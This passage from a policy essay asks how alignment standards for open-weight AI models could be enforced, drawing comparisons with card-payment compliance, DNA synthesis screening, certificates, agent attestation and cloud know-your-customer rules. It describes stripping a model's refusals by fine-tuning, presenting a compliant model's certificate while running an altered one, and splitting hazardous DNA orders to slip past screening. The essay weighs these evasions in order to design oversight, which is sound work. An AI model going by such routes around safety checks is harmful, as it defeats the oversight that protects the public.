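An assessment can also miss serious weaknesses. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for other businesses, had passed one before hackers stole data on more than 100 million cards in 2008. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and restored it about two months later, after a new assessment. The contracts still made Heartland bear much of the cost of the theft, and it agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

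### DNA synthesis

Biologists can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. The danger became clear in 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from chemicals. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies responded by developing screening software. Leading suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

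In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a company that makes DNA, explains how suppliers screen orders. A supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This takes money and time, and sometimes means refusing a sale. A competitor that skips the checks may win the order, so Gammack wants the government to require them.

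The voluntary code has spread unevenly. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so, and large suppliers handle far more orders than small ones, so the share of DNA that is screened is probably much higher than 10%.

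Consortium membership hasn't guaranteed effective checks, though. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Twelve of the 13 Consortium members sent pieces, as did 24 of the 25 other suppliers. Together, the pieces were enough to reconstruct the virus.

The American government first made screening a condition of research funding in 2024. Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), research agencies were to require the scientists they fund to buy only from suppliers that screen. The first stage was due in April 2025, but in May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

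The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the standards institute NIST has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

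An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories buy, which they didn't have under the earlier voluntary guidance.

The policy doesn't cover people who receive no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens falls outside federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other gaps that scientists have noticed. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that people could split a dangerous sequence into short orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't apply to DNA-making machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST has the money to do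 all this work so quickly.

Rules elsewhere were still developing in late 2026:

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Screening as a condition of federal funding | In force by stages until October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741, which would make all gene-synthesis companies screen | Bill before Congress |
| European Union | Compulsory screening, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 |
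| United Kingdom | Screening guidance from 2024 | Voluntary |
| New Zealand | Compulsory screening, as part of a wider law on gene technology | Stalled |
| China | No national screening rule | Some large suppliers follow the Consortium's code |

Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* (2026) found that negotiations over the European proposal had barely begun by the middle of the year. The US Senate bill would have the Commerce Department impose the duty regardless of who the customer is, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

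National rules can still have effects abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers that want their business have to meet American conditions, and Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. This is plausible for suppliers that screen all their orders the same way, but some might screen only their American orders.

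### Why a user can leave an alignment standard at no cost

A model has to meet some technical standards. Its weights must be in a file format that other software can read, and it must exchange text with that software in the way the software expects. As with email standards, developers follow these conventions because otherwise nobody could use what they built.

None of this depends on what the model refuses to do. Suppose someone fine-tunes the 32-billion-parameter model in the running example until it answers questions about weapons. The new file has the same format, size and arrangement of parts as the original, and only some of its numbers differ. The same program can run it on the same graphics card at the same speed. No other computer has to accept the model before it answers.

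The operator of copy D therefore loses nothing technically by abandoning the standard, and gains answers that the original would have refused to give. A rule about refusals is like robots.txt. Everyone can use the same wording, and a developer can build the rule into a model, but a user who ignores it can still get what they want.

Universal adoption makes an email standard harder to leave because anyone who leaves loses contact with more people. But if every developer in the world adopted the same alignment rule, that wouldn't make an altered model less useful to its owner.

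### Could software refuse to run a model?

The programs that run open models might seem to be in the same position as browsers, because a few are very popular and their makers could agree to restrict them to models with approved signatures.

But a browser checks certificates on behalf of its user, who doesn't want to send a password to an impostor. Most of Chrome's code is public, so someone could build a version that accepts Symantec's old certificates, but that wouldn't have helped Symantec, whose customers needed their sites to work in millions of strangers' browsers. A person who wants an uncensored model, by contrast, has to change only their own software. Much of that software is open source, so they could delete the check or use a copy from someone who already has.

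An approved list would therefore protect users who choose to follow it, such as the insurance firm, but it wouldn't bind anyone else. Hosts have more power over uploaders, who need them to reach strangers.

Website certificates also expire, unlike model weights. Since March 2026, a new certificate can last no more than 200 days, so site owners have to keep returning to an authority that browsers still trust. Someone who downloads a model can keep using it without returning to anyone.

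### Could contracts or scarce materials do the job?

A shop needs its bank each time a customer pays by card, so the card companies can stop it from taking card payments if it breaks the rules. The developer of an open-source model can't cut off access in the same way once someone has the weights.

The card system fits better when a business rents an open model from a cloud service. The service could require its customers to run refusal tests, keep their filters on, and put the same duties in contracts with their own clients. It could then fine or disconnect customers who didn't comply. Judging by Verizon's figures, the service would probably also need to check between annual assessments, since a customer can change a model's instructions or filters in minutes.

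The insurance firm could avoid all this by running the model itself, whereas a shop can't build its own Visa.

Synthetic DNA is easier to control than model weights because a supplier makes each piece to order and the customer can't copy it for free over the internet. The nearest equivalent for AI is the chips that run a model, but an ordinary chip can run either a compliant model or an altered one, and its maker usually can't tell which. DNA-making machines pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The new American policy addresses this by requiring new machines to block any job that a verified program hasn't approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.

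DNA screening can also reduce the harm from open models without changing the models themselves. Someone might get advice on a pathogen from copy D, but they would still need biological material to act on it. Mehta and Hopkins describe synthesis as the key point for catching misuse, because that is where a digital sequence becomes physical. HealSecurity reproduced an open letter in which AI developers, sceptics of AI and life scientists asked American legislators to make screening compulsory. A screening rule works the same way whichever model the customer used, though Gronvall points out that people can modify DNA without ordering it from scratch. Screening also does nothing about hacking, harassment or fraud, which require no special material.

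### Agents that need other people's systems

An AI agent that books flights or moves money has to go through an airline's or a bank's computers, which can refuse its requests. Those computers are the most likely place to enforce a shared alignment standard, if one is ever enforced the way email addressing is, where a server can't deliver a badly addressed message.

Technical conventions for agents already exist. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models to outside tools and data, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass tasks to one another. Both deal with how to exchange messages, so an agent built on an uncensored model can still follow them.

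*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running AI system an identifier linked to facts such as its safety certifications, which a bank could check before deciding whether to deal with the system. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, is more limited. Approved shopping agents sign their requests so that merchants can tell them from malicious bots. The signature helps identify the agent but doesn't show that its model follows any particular values.

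Connecting an identity to a model's behaviour would take several steps:

1. A testing organisation checks one exact version of a model and publishes its hash with the results.
2. The computer running the agent produces a signed statement, or attestation, that it has loaded weights with that hash. Some data-centre chips already support this.
3. The bank checks the statement and the test results before it accepts the agent's request.

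Without the second step, an operator could present the certificate for copy A while running copy C. Even with that step, the attestation would also have to cover the model's instructions and tools, because they can change how the model behaves.

Such a system would be costly for small groups. Every fine-tune has a new hash and would need new tests, so banks and airlines might accept a large company's agent but not the Sri Lankan journalists' agent. Whoever kept the list of acceptable tests would have much the same power as browser makers have over certificate authorities. That seems easier to justify for an agent that moves money than for one that only reads public websites.

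The operator of copy D would then lose something by leaving the standard, but only if they wanted the model to act through services that checked for compliance. They could still use the model to write malicious code or a harassing letter and send it themselves.

### Access to large-scale hosting

The largest open models are less portable than the example model. At four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes, over 30 times as much as the example model. Running it quickly for thousands of customers takes many data-centre chips, which most users rent. The companies that own the chips could refuse service to an operator who removed required safeguards.

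*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed using this dependence. Cloud companies would identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing, much as banks identify people who open accounts, and report the riskiest cases. The proposal was aimed mainly at people training advanced models. Applying it to people who run open models would require a further rule about what the cloud company checks.

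A cloud company can't learn much about a model from the customer's identity alone. It would have to inspect the weights or test the model's answers, and hospitals and law firms might object to a supplier looking at systems that handle confidential data. Requiring customers to supply signed test results would be less intrusive, but a dishonest customer could test one model and run another unless the servers could attest to which model they had loaded.

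Such a rule would also work best if all the large providers adopted it. DNA suppliers have shown that a company that skips the checks can win the customers others turn away. An attacker who wants a few hundred answers, rather than a public service, could also run a large model slowly on much less equipment.

### Tools for people who want to comply

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project started in 2020, relies on none of these pressures. It brings companies and volunteers together to build free security tools. One of them, Scorecard, checks whether a software project follows good practices, such as having a second person review changes, and scores it out of ten. Another, Sigstore, makes it easier to sign software and check who published it. In 2025 OpenSSF released a tool that signs AI models in a similar way.

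Nobody has to use these tools, and the Foundation can't remove an unsigned model from anyone's computer. The tools are useful because they make good practice easier. The Common Mechanism, screening software developed with experts from four continents, does something similar for DNA suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues say its makers had in mind suppliers that have no biosecurity experts and may not know where to start.

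Fine-tuners of open models need the same kind of help. A free program could rerun the parent model's refusal tests on a modified version, compare the two sets of answers and fill in the new model card. The insurance firm might run it because it takes an afternoon and reassures clients. A student could run a shorter version on borrowed hardware. Cloud services and large customers could then ask for the results without requiring every small developer to invent its own tests. Someone would still have to pay to keep the questions up to date and translate them into Hausa.
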